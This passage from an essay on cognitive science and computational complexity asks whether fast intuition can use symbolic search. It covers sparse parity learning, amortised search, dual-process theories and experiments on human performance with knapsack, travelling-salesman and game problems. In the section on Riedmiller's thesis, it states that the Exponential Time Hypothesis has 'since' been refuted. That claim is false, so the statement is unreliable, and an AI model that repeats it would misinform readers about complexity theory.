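The network learned this method from nothing but pairs of numbers and their sums. Memorising the training pairs fitted them just as well, so something other than fit must have favoured the method that works for new pairs. The essay does not explain what. Programs are discrete and extremely numerous, and it isn't clear why gradient descent, which uses only local information in a continuous space, should find a compact one. The example is also tiny, and the essay accepts that networks may not always learn this way. But if the hypothesis is right, networks sometimes store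 compact models as learned features.

### Rules that give no partial credit

Gradient descent works best when a partly correct answer scores better than a wrong one. A network that has learned to recognise seats but not chair legs will already classify some chairs correctly. For some other rules, a partly correct answer scores no better than a wrong one. An example is a panel with 50 switches and a lamp, where only three of the switches matter and the lamp is on when an odd number of those three are on. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a sparse parity.

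Suppose the three switches are 2, 5 and 9, and a learner has found 2 and 5. Predictions based on those two are right whenever switch 9 is off, which is half the time, so the learner would do just as well by tossing a coin. The learner has plenty of information, since about 20 random examples are usually enough to rule out every wrong combination. The difficulty is the number of combinations to check:

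| Switches that matter | Combinations of 50 switches | Combinations of 100 switches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | 161,700 |
| 6 | 16 million | 1.2 billion |
| 10 | 10 billion | 17 trillion |

With n switches of which k matter, the number of combinations grows roughly as n^k.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained fifteen network designs on panels of 10 to 30 switches, of which two to four mattered. With a suitable learning rate, every design found the rule within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. In most designs, the error barely changed for a long time and then fell suddenly.

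Barak and colleagues show that training strengthens the right connections a little at a time, long before the error reveals any progress. If the networks were instead guessing until something worked, some runs would have succeeded early by luck, but none of a million did. Training time still grows as n to a power proportional to k, and no network trained by gradient descent can avoid this if the gradients contain a constant amount of noise. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) adds that the network's initial activity must be varied enough for the number of combinations. Otherwise, the gradients are zero whichever switches matter, and the network can't begin to learn.

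An old symbolic method does far better. Suppose the lamp is on when switches 2 and 6 are on, and off when 2, 6 and 9 are on. Adding switch 9 changed the lamp, so switch 9 must matter. Each example gives an equation about odd and even numbers, and a learner can combine these equations, as in school algebra, until it knows whether each switch matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this method can solve the problem exactly because it uses individual examples, while methods that use only averages over many examples can't learn arbitrary parities efficiently. Here the discrete, rule-following method is much faster than the neural network, the opposite of what step four would suggest.

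The algebra fails if the lamp sometimes gives the wrong signal, because combining equations also combines their errors. In December 2025, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* reported that no known algorithm for the noisy version had an exponent that grew more slowly than k. People usually learn from noisy evidence, so neither format would make such rules easy to learn. But most of what people learn is more like recognizing chairs than working out the lamp's rule.

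### Searching once and answering many times

A long search matters less if the learner does it only once. Someone who tests all 19,600 combinations of three switches against 20 examples makes at most 392,000 checks. After that, they can predict the lamp by looking at three switches. Including the search, this averages about 395 steps per question over a thousand questions and about 3.4 over a million. Spreading the work over many predictions in this way is called amortisation, and an experienced driver saves effort in the same way.

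Amortisation works well here because one rule answers every question. The museum problem is different because each new floor plan requires a new search. A network could train on thousands of solved plans and learn to suggest good positions for the guards quickly, but it couldn't be right about every plan. If fast training produced a network that quickly solved every case, training the network and then running it would be a fast method for an NP-hard problem. This would contradict P ≠ NP, or a slightly stronger version of it if the training involves chance.

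Šír also argues, in *A Computational Perspective on Neural-Symbolic Integration*, that because a network takes the same number of steps on every question, it wastes computation on easy questions and must fail on some hard ones. A network can get around this limit by running repeatedly on its own output, as language models do when they write out their reasoning, but then it no longer answers immediately.

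Making a system faster can also limit the size of the cases it handles. Suppose you want to know whether you can drive from one place to another on one-way streets. Two rules answer this for any map: you can get from X to Y if a street leads from X to Y, or if a street leads from X to some place Z and you can get from Z to Y. A network with a fixed number of inputs and layers handles maps only up to a certain size, and Šír argues that it would have to be exponentially large to cover every possible route. Many systems that combine neural networks with logic give up some of this generality in exchange for speed.

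Fast answers to familiar questions therefore reveal little about how a system will handle new ones. While the adding network still relied on memory, it answered its training pairs as quickly and accurately as it did later, but its answers to all other pairs were no better than chance. A trained network usually comes with no guarantee about its next answer, whereas the greedy rule-learner has a proven limit on the length of its rule.

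The stored result of a search can still be symbolic. "Check switches 2, 5 and 9" is a short rule made of discrete parts, and a person who knows it can predict the lamp almost immediately. Step four is therefore too strong. NP-hardness is a good reason to think that fast thinking relies on searches that learning or evolution has already done, but those searches may have produced rules, learned features, or learned features that encode rules.

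## Whether symbolic search is reserved for deliberate reasoning

The fifth step of the argument is that symbolic search, if people do it at all, belongs to deliberate reasoning. The better reasons for thinking so have little to do with NP-hardness. Slowness is a poor reason to link the two, although the link looks natural because a hard search takes a long time and deliberate reasoning is slow.

### What a search needs

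When you can't deduce any more digits in a sudoku, you can suppose that a certain square contains a 4 and work out what follows. If you end up with two 4s in one row, you go back and try a 7. You have to remember where to go back to, and that the 4 is a supposition rather than a digit you have proved. You also have to work one step at a time, because each deduction depends on the one before. System 2, as Evans and Stanovich describe it, is well suited to this. It uses working memory, can keep suppositions apart from beliefs, and is typically serial and rule-based.

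A long search doesn't need much memory. Someone going through every combination of 20 yes-or-no choices, more than a million in all, only has to keep track of the current one. They could do this with 20 coins, turning them over to count upwards in binary.

Allen Newell made a similar distinction between two kinds of search. Knowledge search means finding something you already know that applies to the situation, and problem space search means trying out steps to see where they lead. A chess player who recognises a position and recalls the standard reply is using knowledge search, while one who thinks "if I take the pawn, the bishop takes my knight" is using problem space search. Rosenbloom (2025), in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, identifies knowledge search with System 1 and problem space search with System 2.

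Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, uses complexity theory to match neural networks with System 1 and symbolic systems with System 2. A neural network goes straight from examples to an answer for the next case, while a symbolic system finds a rule and then applies it. Riedmiller argues that an intelligent reasoner must solve any solvable problem given unlimited time, give the best available answer when time is limited, and generalize from few examples. A network that answers in one pass can't work longer on a harder problem, while a symbolic system can but would need far too long on many problems.

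Riedmiller's example is a person who wants one of every candy bar in the country and looks for the fewest shops that together stock them all. This is a set cover problem, like the staffing problem. At one step a second, finding the best answer for 100 bars would take about 4 × 10^22 years. The greedy method takes under three hours and gives a list with at most 5.6 times as many shops as necessary. Riedmiller concludes that System 1 has to supply shortcuts for System 2.

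The example doesn't quite support the matching, though. The greedy method is itself a symbolic procedure with explicit steps, so neural networks aren't the only quick, approximate methods. Riedmiller also relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, since refuted, and on language models' trouble with long sums and puzzles in 2025, which is weak evidence of what such systems can do now.

### A thousand times more time

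Suppose, very generously, that System 1 could search through every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices in one second, and that System 2 has a thousand times as long, about 17 minutes. If each added choice doubles the work, the extra time allows only ten more choices, the same number as if the neurons were a thousand times faster. The first column of results in the table shows this case. The other columns show how many choices the same mind could handle if the work grew more slowly and 100 choices still took one second.

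| Time | Work grows as 2^n | Work grows as 2^√n | Work grows as n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 17 minutes | 110 | 400 | 3,200 |
| 12 days | 120 | 900 | 100,000 |

In the 2^√n column, n = 100 takes 2^10 steps. Ten more doublings allow 2^20 steps, which is enough for n = 400. This column is only an illustration, because nobody knows a method this fast for finding symbolic models in general.

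If each additional choice doubles the search time, someone who thought about one problem for 80 years without sleeping could handle only 31 more choices than in the first second. So if NP-hardness keeps symbolic search out of System 1, it keeps it out of System 2 as well. The general problem is too hard for both, so the fact that System 2 is slower doesn't by itself justify the argument's fifth step.

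Extra time helps more when the search is small. At the four to ten mental steps a second in Zylberberg and colleagues' model, one second is enough to go through the combinations of two or three choices, if each combination takes one step. Seventeen minutes is enough for 12 or 13. The extra time adds about ten choices, which is a large gain on three but a small one on 100. Step five is therefore reasonable if it means that people search deliberately through small problems. But the problems people face usually involve more than a dozen choices, so something has to narrow those choices down first.

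### Good guesses and cheap checks

Because answers to problems in NP are easy to check, the two systems could divide the labour, with learned features proposing an answer and deliberate reasoning testing it. How well this works depends on the quality of the proposals. Suppose a problem has 50 yes-or-no choices and a single solution, and a person can check one complete guess per second. If intuition gets each choice right with a certain probability, independently of the others, the average search looks like this:

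| Chance of getting each choice right | Average number of guesses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure luck) | 1.1 million billion | 36 million years |
| 80% | 70,000 | 19 hours |
| 90% | 194 | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 1.7 | 2 seconds |

Better intuition helps far more than extra time, but the number of guesses still grows exponentially. With 500 choices, the person whose intuition is right 90% of the time would need almost 10^23 guesses. If P ≠ NP, learned features can't propose good answers in every case, just as a trained network couldn't place the guards in every museum.

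Some claims are also hard to check. A school with 100 teachers can easily confirm that a particular team of ten can cover every lesson, but to confirm that no smaller team could, it might have to rule out nearly two trillion teams of nine. Similarly, a person can check that a rule fits the examples much more easily than that it is the shortest rule that does. A mind that guesses and checks will therefore tend to settle for the first rule that fits.

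LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, found some signs of this in people's mistakes. They used answers from over 1,700 people to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small changes to a program for the correct rule, and the researchers kept a changed program only if it produced exactly that wrong answer. The programs they kept explained about half of the mistakes they studied. On the puzzles where they could compare the two methods, the language model's proposals explained 52% of the mistakes, while trying all of the more than 16 million possible changes to a single line explained only 26%. Their own method therefore shows how much searching a good proposer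 can avoid.

Most of the programs that reproduced people's mistakes were simpler than the right one. About 21% of the explained mistakes came from rules that fitted some of the examples but not all. In one half of the puzzles, 41% of these rules fitted the first example or examples on the screen and failed on a later one, as if the person had stopped checking too early. But 77% of the explained mistakes came from rules that fitted none of the examples. Some of those people may have found a good rule and applied it badly, or not checked at all. LeGris and colleagues stress that their programs describe the rule a person ended up with, not how the person found it.

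Other models use the same division of labour to explain thinking. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), hypotheses are statements in ordinary English, and a program computes how well each one predicts the data. Language models alone did not behave like people on the same tasks. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) describes a solver for ARC puzzles that represents objects as patterns binding roles to fillers, much like Smolensky's. Similarities between the patterns act as System 1 intuitions and guide a System 2 search for a program. Joffe and Eliasmith call it the most cognitively plausible solver so far, but it solved only 10.8% of one set of puzzles and 3% of another, compared with their figure of 85% for people.

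### A small model for the occasion

Another way to keep a search small is to build a new model for each question and leave nearly everything out of it. In *Modeling open-world cognition as on-demand synthesis of probabilistic models* (2025), Lionel Wong, Katherine Collins and colleagues tested a system that does this, which they call a Model Synthesis Architecture. They start from the idea that an ideal reasoner would use everything it knows to answer any question, which takes far too much computation. They propose that people instead pick out the relevant knowledge, turn it into a small model, and reason carefully inside that.

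Suppose someone wants to know how strong a rower called Val is. They might assume that half of all rowers are strong, that a rower tries hard in 80% of races, and that the chance of winning depends on both:

| | Tries hard | Doesn't try hard |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 30% |
| Weak | 30% | 10% |

On these invented numbers, a strong rower wins 78% of races and a weak one 26%. If Val wins three races, Bayes' rule gives a 96% chance that Val is strong. If Val then loses a fourth, that chance falls to 89%, while the chance that Val wasn't trying in that race rises from 20% to 59%. The two judgments are consistent because they come from the same model. The model is small enough to calculate by hand, since Val's strength and the effort in four races allow only 32 combinations. If the reasoner added the weather, the oars, Val's sleep and everything else that might matter, for a total of 300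 yes-or-no variables, there would be about 10^90 combinations.

Wong and colleagues' system works in stages, and at most of them a language model proposes several versions and the system keeps the best:

1. It translates the observations and questions into code.
2. It adds background knowledge in ordinary language, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster.
3. Together with this, it lists which variables depend on which.
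4. It writes a small program that contains these variables and their probabilities.
5. It runs the program many times, keeps the runs that match the observations, and reads off the answers.

The first four stages are mostly the work of learned features, and the fifth is symbolic.

The researchers compared this system with people who read short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Participants answered eight questions about each story, such as how strong an athlete was, how much effort they made in a certain match and who would win the next one. They gave five answers to each question to show how unsure they were. In the first experiment, the story explained how the sport worked. In the second it left most of this out, and in the third it also included remarks that other participants had made up, such as that an athlete had pulled a muscle or just had an energy drink.

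The system's answers matched people's about as closely as one half of the participants' answers matched the other half's. They were closer to people's than the answers the same language model gave without writing a program, whether or not it reasoned step by step first. The gap was largest in the third experiment, with its unpredictable remarks, while in the biathlon the system and the language model alone did about equally well. When the language model alone disagreed with people, it often seemed to overreact to surprises. For example, one loss by a fast runner could cancel or reverse its judgment of the runner, whereas Val's one loss changes the small model's estimate only a little.

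This is good evidence that people's judgments about such stories are related to one another as they would be if they came from a small causal model, but weaker evidence that people construct such a model. The third experiment had only 20 judges, and people's answers varied a lot. The language model was Llama 3.1, released in 2024, and a stronger one might close the gap. The system also had trouble inventing new concepts, and it couldn't handle remarks like "until he rolled his ankle in match 4" before the researchers gave it an example of how to represent time.

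The experiments also don't show that the reasoning was deliberate, because the researchers didn't rush the participants or occupy their working memory. If people do work this way, though, the hard search is for a relevant model, and in this system learned features narrow that search.

### Slow searches that nobody deliberates about

Learning offers another reason not to equate slow search with deliberate search. In 1967 Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters generated by a small finite automaton, without telling them there were rules. Afterwards they could sort new strings by whether they followed the rules considerably better than chance, although they could say little about what the rules were. Gold proved that finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of labelled strings is NP-hard, but the participants may have learned something easier. Later studies found that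 much of their success could come from knowing which letters often occur next to each other, which can be learned by counting pairs of letters, without any search.

Time alone doesn't explain how children learn. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has about 79 million waking seconds in five years. If the child learned by trying every combination, they could search over only 26 more yes-or-no choices in that time than in one second. So learning also has to depend on something that narrows the search, such as useful biases, helpful examples or adjustments that gradually improve the answer. Learning can do this without deliberation, and amortisation then makes the result available to quick thinking.

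Intuition isn't always quick, so something similar might happen over minutes or hours. In *Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models*, Ron Sun adds that people have some control over their intuition, and that explicit thinking may be present from the start instead of beginning later. Sun and Sébastien Hélie have modelled what happens when someone gives up on a puzzle, goes for a walk and suddenly sees the answer. In their model, implicit processing continues while explicit processing pauses. A simpler explanation for some of these cases is that a break lets a wrong idea fade.

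Step five is therefore plausible at most for the search people do when they use what they know, not for the search involved in learning it.

### Quick answers to a trick question

The best-known illustration of the two systems is a question about a bat and a ball. Together they cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. In the standard account, System 1 produces the answer 10 cents, and only people who stop to deliberate correct it.

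Researchers test this by asking people to answer the same problem twice. In the version that *Adieu Bias* describes, participants first memorise the positions of four dots in a grid of nine squares. They then answer the problem before a deadline, which was three seconds for one type of problem, and identify the grid they memorised. Since the dots occupy working memory and the deadline leaves no time to think, the first answer should come from System 1. Participants can then take as long as they like to answer again.

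Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, used this kind of test in seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem. People who got the second answer right had often got the first one right too. According to a British Psychological Society summary of Bago and De Neys's work, people corrected a wrong first answer about 10% of the time and were right from the start about 30% of the time. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* (2023) reviews similar findings, in which time pressure and a second task make correct answers only slightly rarer.

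Other evidence fits the standard account better. In *Slower is not always better* (2017), people who solved the bat-and-ball problem correctly took longer than those who answered 10 cents. They may have corrected themselves, or they may have had the right answer early and taken time to check it. Across 59 studies with more than 72,000 participants, people often kept the wrong answer after further thought, and many kept it even when simple arithmetic contradicted it.

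People who give the wrong answer may still notice that something is off. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* (2018) discusses this possibility, and a 2013 experiment by De Neys and colleagues supports it. People who answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem were less confident in that answer than in their answer to a version with no trap, where 10 cents was correct.

This is weak evidence against step five, because the problem takes very little search. Once you take away the extra dollar, 10 cents remain for two equal prices, so you halve it. Someone who has practised similar problems can apply the rule at once, and *Adieu Bias* reports that a short explanation was enough for most of its French-speaking participants to get such problems right in their first, hurried answers. That is a good reason to reject the idea that only deliberate thinking can be logical or mathematical.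 But people who recall or apply a rule quickly aren't searching for one, so their quick answers tell us little about where search happens.

### Logic without effort

People can also make simple logical inferences automatically. In 2011 Simon Handley and colleagues asked people to judge either whether the conclusion of an argument followed or whether it was believable. In the argument "if something is made of ice, it is hot; this cup is made of ice; so this cup is hot", the conclusion follows but isn't believable. People who judged believability made more mistakes when it conflicted with logic, which suggests that they had drawn the conclusion without meaning to. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat automatic inferences of this kind as evidence that fast thinking uses language-like structures.

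In 2022 Omid Ghasemi and colleagues cast doubt on this reading. They included invalid arguments that look like valid ones, such as "if something is made of ice, it is cold; this cup is cold; so it is made of ice", and found that these interfered with judgments of believability just as much as the valid ones did. People had apparently responded to a surface pattern that usually goes with validity. A learned feature could detect such a pattern, so we can't tell from these experiments whether automatic inference is symbolic.

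Complexity theory wouldn't rule out symbolic reasoning without deliberation. Take rules like "if it rains, the match is off" and "if the match is off, Tom stays at home". Starting from the fact that it rains, a reasoner can apply each rule once and collect the conclusions without guessing, and the time this takes grows only in proportion to the total length of the rules. Guessing starts when a rule has alternatives in its conclusion, such as "if the match is off, Tom stays at home or visits Eva". The reasoner may then have to follow both possibilities, and every further rule of this kind can double the number of cases.

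In 1993 Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde designed a neural network that makes easy inferences, such as concluding from "John gave Mary a book" that Mary owns the book and could sell it. The units for Mary fire at the same moment as those for the receiver, and the units for John at the same moment as those for the giver, so the network doesn't confuse the two. Many rules can apply at once, so the time it takes depends on how many inferences lie between the fact and the conclusion, not on how many facts and rules it stores. The network shows that fast, automatic thinking could use symbolic rules, as long as only a few things fill roles at a time.

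Even applying one rule can require a search. Checking a rule that begins "if there are 300 people who are all friends with one another" means solving Fortnow's Facebook problem. Newell, Rosenbloom and Milind Tambe ran into a milder form of this in the late 1980s with Soar, a symbolic program intended as a model of the whole mind. Soar learned new rules from its own problem-solving, and some of their conditions took so long to match that learning made the program slower. They addressed this by restricting what a condition could express. Knowledge search, Newell's counterpart of System 1, was fast only if the rules had a simple enough form.

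So complexity theory supports a division between tasks that need guessing and tasks that don't, which is different from the division between symbols and learned features.

### Whether there are two systems at all

Step five also assumes that deliberate reasoning is a single kind of process with a stable set of properties. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) dispute this in *The Insidious Number Two*, restating an argument they had made before. Psychologists commonly assume that mental processes are either unconscious, efficient, unintentional and uncontrollable, or conscious, inefficient, intentional and controllable. They argue that nobody has shown these features to be correlated, that there are good reasons to expect no correlation, and that cognitive scientists should abandon this two-type division.

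*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, a forum post, recounts one of their own examples, the bat-and-ball problem. The answer of 10 cents is uncontrollable, in that no experiment has managed to make another answer come to mind first. But it is intentional, because it occurs only to people who are trying to solve the problem. Similarly, when people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, they intend to make the estimate but can't stop the ease of recall from influencing it. Both are textbook cases of System 1, but they combine a System 1 feature, being uncontrollable, with a System 2 feature, being intentional.

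Gordon Pennycook and four colleagues, including De Neys, Evans and Stanovich, replied that a dual-process theory needs only one defining distinction, such as whether a process is autonomous, and that recent theorists have already rejected the long lists of features. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else can't produce any predictions. They also quoted recent work in which several of their critics still described one type of process as fast and the other as slow.

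Both sides are partly right. If deliberate processes are by definition the ones that occupy working memory, the theory predicts at least that a second task occupying working memory will disturb them. But step five also needs a correlation between working memory and symbolic search, which nobody can infer from NP-hardness or from the name "System 2". Researchers have to measure it one task at a time.

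Some critics go further and hold that one kind of process is enough. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, and often the same ones. If so, Sloman's version is wrong, because it assigns rules to only one system. The argument is less of a problem for Evans and Stanovich, who list "rule-based" only as a typical feature of deliberate reasoning, but it means that nothing in the definitions supports step five.

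Chess provides a more direct test. In 1996 Trevor Robbins and colleagues asked players to choose moves in unfamiliar positions while doing a second task. Repeating a word aloud made no difference, but both weaker and stronger players chose worse moves when they had to produce random numbers, which takes up attention, or tap out a pattern on a keypad, which takes up spatial memory. Step five needs this kind of evidence, but choosing a move also depends partly on recognising familiar patterns, and the second task might have disrupted that too.

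*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* suggests a way to accept the evidence without assuming two separate systems. If each step of deliberate reasoning is automatic, and working memory passes its result to the next step, then System 2 is System 1 used repeatedly. Zylberberg and colleagues' model, in which rules compete, works this way. A person stuck on a sudoku would then rely on learned features to notice a promising square and to see that two 4s are in one row, and on working memory to hold the guess being tested and the point to return to if it fails.

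## How people perform on NP-hard problems

If people reason deliberately by searching, they should fail more often on problems that need more search, and should spend longer on them. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested this by giving people NP-hard problems small enough to attempt by hand. The experimenter usually supplies the parts, the rules and the goal, so these tasks are symbolic by design. They can show that people are able to search for a solution, but not that people find their everyday models of the world by searching.

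### Packing a knapsack

Another version of the knapsack problem from Rensink's proof asks for the most valuable set of items within the weight limit. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight such problems on a screen that added up the values and weights. Each person had two attempts at each problem and up to four minutes per attempt. They took 172 seconds on average and found the best set 37% of the time.

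Participants did better than random search, which would have succeeded about 10% of the time. A typical participant tried only 14 different sets of items, while the average problem had 1,381 ways to fill the knapsack. Their answers were worth 97.4% of the best possible value, but a randomly filled knapsack was already worth 85.3%.

Most people began with the greedy method, adding the items with the most value for their weight, and then swapped items to improve the result. Murawski and Bossaerts used Sahni-k to measure how far the greedy method falls short on a problem. Sahni-k is the smallest number of items that someone has to choose by trying combinations before the greedy method can complete the best set. People succeeded less often as Sahni-k rose. On problems with a high Sahni-k, those who swapped several items at once did better.

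A table like Kube's can also solve knapsack problems, but even the first of the eight problems would have needed about 109 bits of memory, far more than people can hold in mind. The size of that table didn't predict success. Limited memory also showed in how rarely people removed a wrong item they had added early on, so their first full knapsack strongly influenced their final selection.

Among people who found the best set on their first attempt, 31% missed it on the second. Many probably hadn't known they had found it. This is what one would expect if they were searching, since the screen shows what a set is worth but not whether a better one exists. People also kept going long after their average improvement had fallen to zero. Those who spent longer found slightly more valuable sets but were no more likely to find the best one.

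Twenty people is a small sample, but an earlier study of 124 people found the same effect of Sahni-k. So did *Not so smart?*, a 2023 experiment on "smart" drugs in which people solved about half of the problems. The drugs made people put in more effort, but of lower quality. All three studies used the same eight problems, so they are better evidence that the result holds across people than across problems.

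### One set of items, easy and hard questions

A small example shows why two problems of the same size can differ so much.

| Item | Value | Weight (kg) | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 15 | 6 | 2.5 |
| C | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| D | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the limit is 10 kg. The greedy method takes A and then B, which together weigh exactly 10 kg and are worth 27. No other set that fits is worth more, because A and B have the highest value per kilogram and fill the whole limit, so Sahni-k is 0.

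If the limit rises to 13 kg, the greedy method takes A and B again, and nothing else fits into the remaining 3 kg. The best set is B and C, worth 29. Choosing one item first and filling the rest greedily doesn't find it, since starting with C leads to C and A, worth 26, and starting with B leads back to A and B. Both B and C have to be chosen first, so Sahni-k is 2. A person who has already packed A and B must replace A, which looks like the best item, with C.

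In the yes-or-no version, the limit is still 13 kg and the task is to decide whether any set within it reaches a target value. There are 32 possible sets whatever the target, but some targets are much easier to judge than others.

| Target | Answer | Sets that reach it | Distance from the best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | 7 | 0.17 |
| 29 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | No | 0 | 0.02 |
| 45 | No | 0 | 0.30 |

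The last column is the gap between the target and 29, divided by 54, the value of all the items together. Researchers call it instance complexity, which is a confusing name because the hardest problems have the lowest numbers. A target of 20 is easy because A and B together are worth more than that. A target of 45 is easy because 13 kg would be worth only 39 even if every kilogram were as valuable as A. That argument doesn't rule out 30, so a person has to go through the sets or find a better argument.

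### Time and errors on harder instances

Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, tested whether measures of computational hardness predict how well people perform. In one task, 24 people worked on satisfiability problems presented as light bulbs and switches. In another, 23 people worked on travelling-salesman problems, deciding whether a route through all the cities could stay under a given length. The researchers compared the results with an earlier knapsack experiment. Within each task, all the problems were the same size.

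| Task | Size | Time allowed | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 5 variables | 110 s | 60 s | 87% |
| Travelling salesman | 20 cities | 40 s | 32 s | 85% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 s (fixed) | 25 s | 83% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In all three tasks, people made the most mistakes on problems where the constraints were neither loose nor tight, so that a random problem was about equally likely to have a solution or not. These problems are also the hardest on average for computer programs. Among problems that had a solution, people were more accurate and faster on those with many solutions. Instance complexity explained 74% of the differences in accuracy between travelling-salesman problems and 47% between knapsack problems, but only 17% between satisfiability problems.

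The time people spent matched the theory less closely. They spent about 39 seconds less on loose satisfiability problems than on balanced ones, but about 8 seconds more on tight ones, which had more conditions to read. In the travelling-salesman task, they spent about 8 seconds less on loose problems than on balanced ones, and hardly any less on tight ones.

When the answer was no, people did better on problems further from the borderline. Franco and colleagues infer that people rule out many possibilities at once, as the calculation with 39 does. Someone who tried sets at random would take as long to give up on a target of 45 as on a target of 30, since no set reaches either.

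Slower and less accurate answers near the borderline are weak evidence of search, though, because they have a simpler explanation. In 1967 Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found that people take longer to say which of two digits is larger when the digits are close together. Similarly, someone who glances at the five items and guesses that they could pack about 28 would reject 45, accept 20 and hesitate over 29 and 30, without searching. The swaps recorded in the knapsack experiment are better evidence, because they show people moving from one set of items to another.

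Responding to computational difficulty doesn't require language. In *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, two monkeys worked on a version of the knapsack problem and took longer when considering one item at a time wasn't enough to solve it. *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* used the same measures with 20 people, who answered yes-or-no knapsack problems in a brain scanner and got 78% right.

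### Short tours in nearly linear time

The travelling-salesman results are very different when people draw a tour instead of judging whether one exists. Ten cities allow 181,440 tours, and 120 cities allow about 10^196. In 2000 Graham, Joshi and Pizlo reported that people took roughly the same time per city regardless of the number of cities. But they tested only six people, including themselves, on problems with at most 30 cities.

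Dry, Lee and colleagues ran a better test in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (2006). After three practice tours, forty people each drew one tour at each of 12 sizes, from 10 to 120 points. The average time was about 6 seconds plus 1.7 seconds per point, or 23 seconds for 10 points and 212 for 120. That is a ninefold increase, whereas time proportional to n² would have risen 144-fold. Five other people traced finished tours to measure drawing time, and subtracting it left about 1.1 seconds of thinking per point. A second experiment with 70 other people gave the same pattern.

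On problems with more than 70 points, people's tours were about 11% longer than the best known ones, while a random tour of 120 points would be roughly seven times as long as the best one. People spent so little time per point that they can't have compared more than a tiny fraction of the possible tours.

None of this contradicts the hardness proof, which concerns finding the shortest tour. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed that, for points on a flat surface, a polynomial-time method can find a tour within any chosen percentage of the shortest. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) suggest that people also do so well because few problems are really hard and good heuristics exploit the structure of typical ones. They studied 28 people on 28 problems and gave them feedback on the length of their tours.

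People seem to rely heavily on vision to find good tours. Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, describe people as grouping the cities into clusters and then refining a rough overall tour. To test people when they couldn't judge a tour by eye, they gave half of 50 cities one colour and half another, and counted the distance double for moves between colours. On ordinary problems people perform much alike, but here their tours ranged from 3% to 32% worse than the best. When people couldn't see a good tour, they reasoned their way to different ones. Several changed colour only twice per tour, while one averaged 22 changes.

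*Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest data set, with over 20 million tours drawn by 1,107 people for 150,000 layouts of 10 to 24 cities. The tours were again about 10% longer than the shortest possible. People paused for a long time before their first move, which suggests that they planned at least part of the tour before drawing it. But these people were highly practised, having drawn almost 19,000 tours each on average. The evidence about untrained people still comes mainly from smaller studies like that of Dry and colleagues.

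These results partly support step four of the argument, because people can use perception to give quick, good answers to an NP-hard problem without searching through the possibilities. But a clustering process that builds groups within groups is itself structured, so we can't tell from the drawings whether it uses symbols, learned features or both.

### Looking further ahead

Practice could make a person search less, because they recognise familiar patterns instead, or it could make them search deeper. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a game in which two players each try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. A game on one fixed board isn't NP-hard, but the number of possible continuations similarly explodes as a player looks further ahead.

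One model represents a player as a program that scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth. The program then explores the most promising continuations, drops the bad ones and sometimes overlooks a pattern. Fitted to the games of 40 people, the model predicted 41% of their moves exactly. It also predicted, less precisely, how long they thought and which squares they looked at.

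In the main experiment, 30 people played the game over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about one move, even though they played faster. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to win about 63% of games against their earlier selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Among 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones, planning depth also increased with experience.

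Another 30 people played with 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned only about 0.6 of a move deeper with 20 seconds than with 5, as one would expect if each further move multiplied the work about ninefold. They didn't play better with more time, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

The estimated depth of four to six moves is probably too high, because the model stops searching at random and often continues after its decision is settled. A version with a more sensible stopping rule gives lower estimates. Depth increases with practice under either rule.

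*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the study in an old debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The data suggest that the two work together. Experts were better at reconstructing from memory exactly those patterns that the model uses to score positions. If they recognise the patterns faster, they can examine more positions per second and so look further ahead. This fits poorly with a strict division between fast learned features and slow symbolic search, because the learned features speed up each step of the search.

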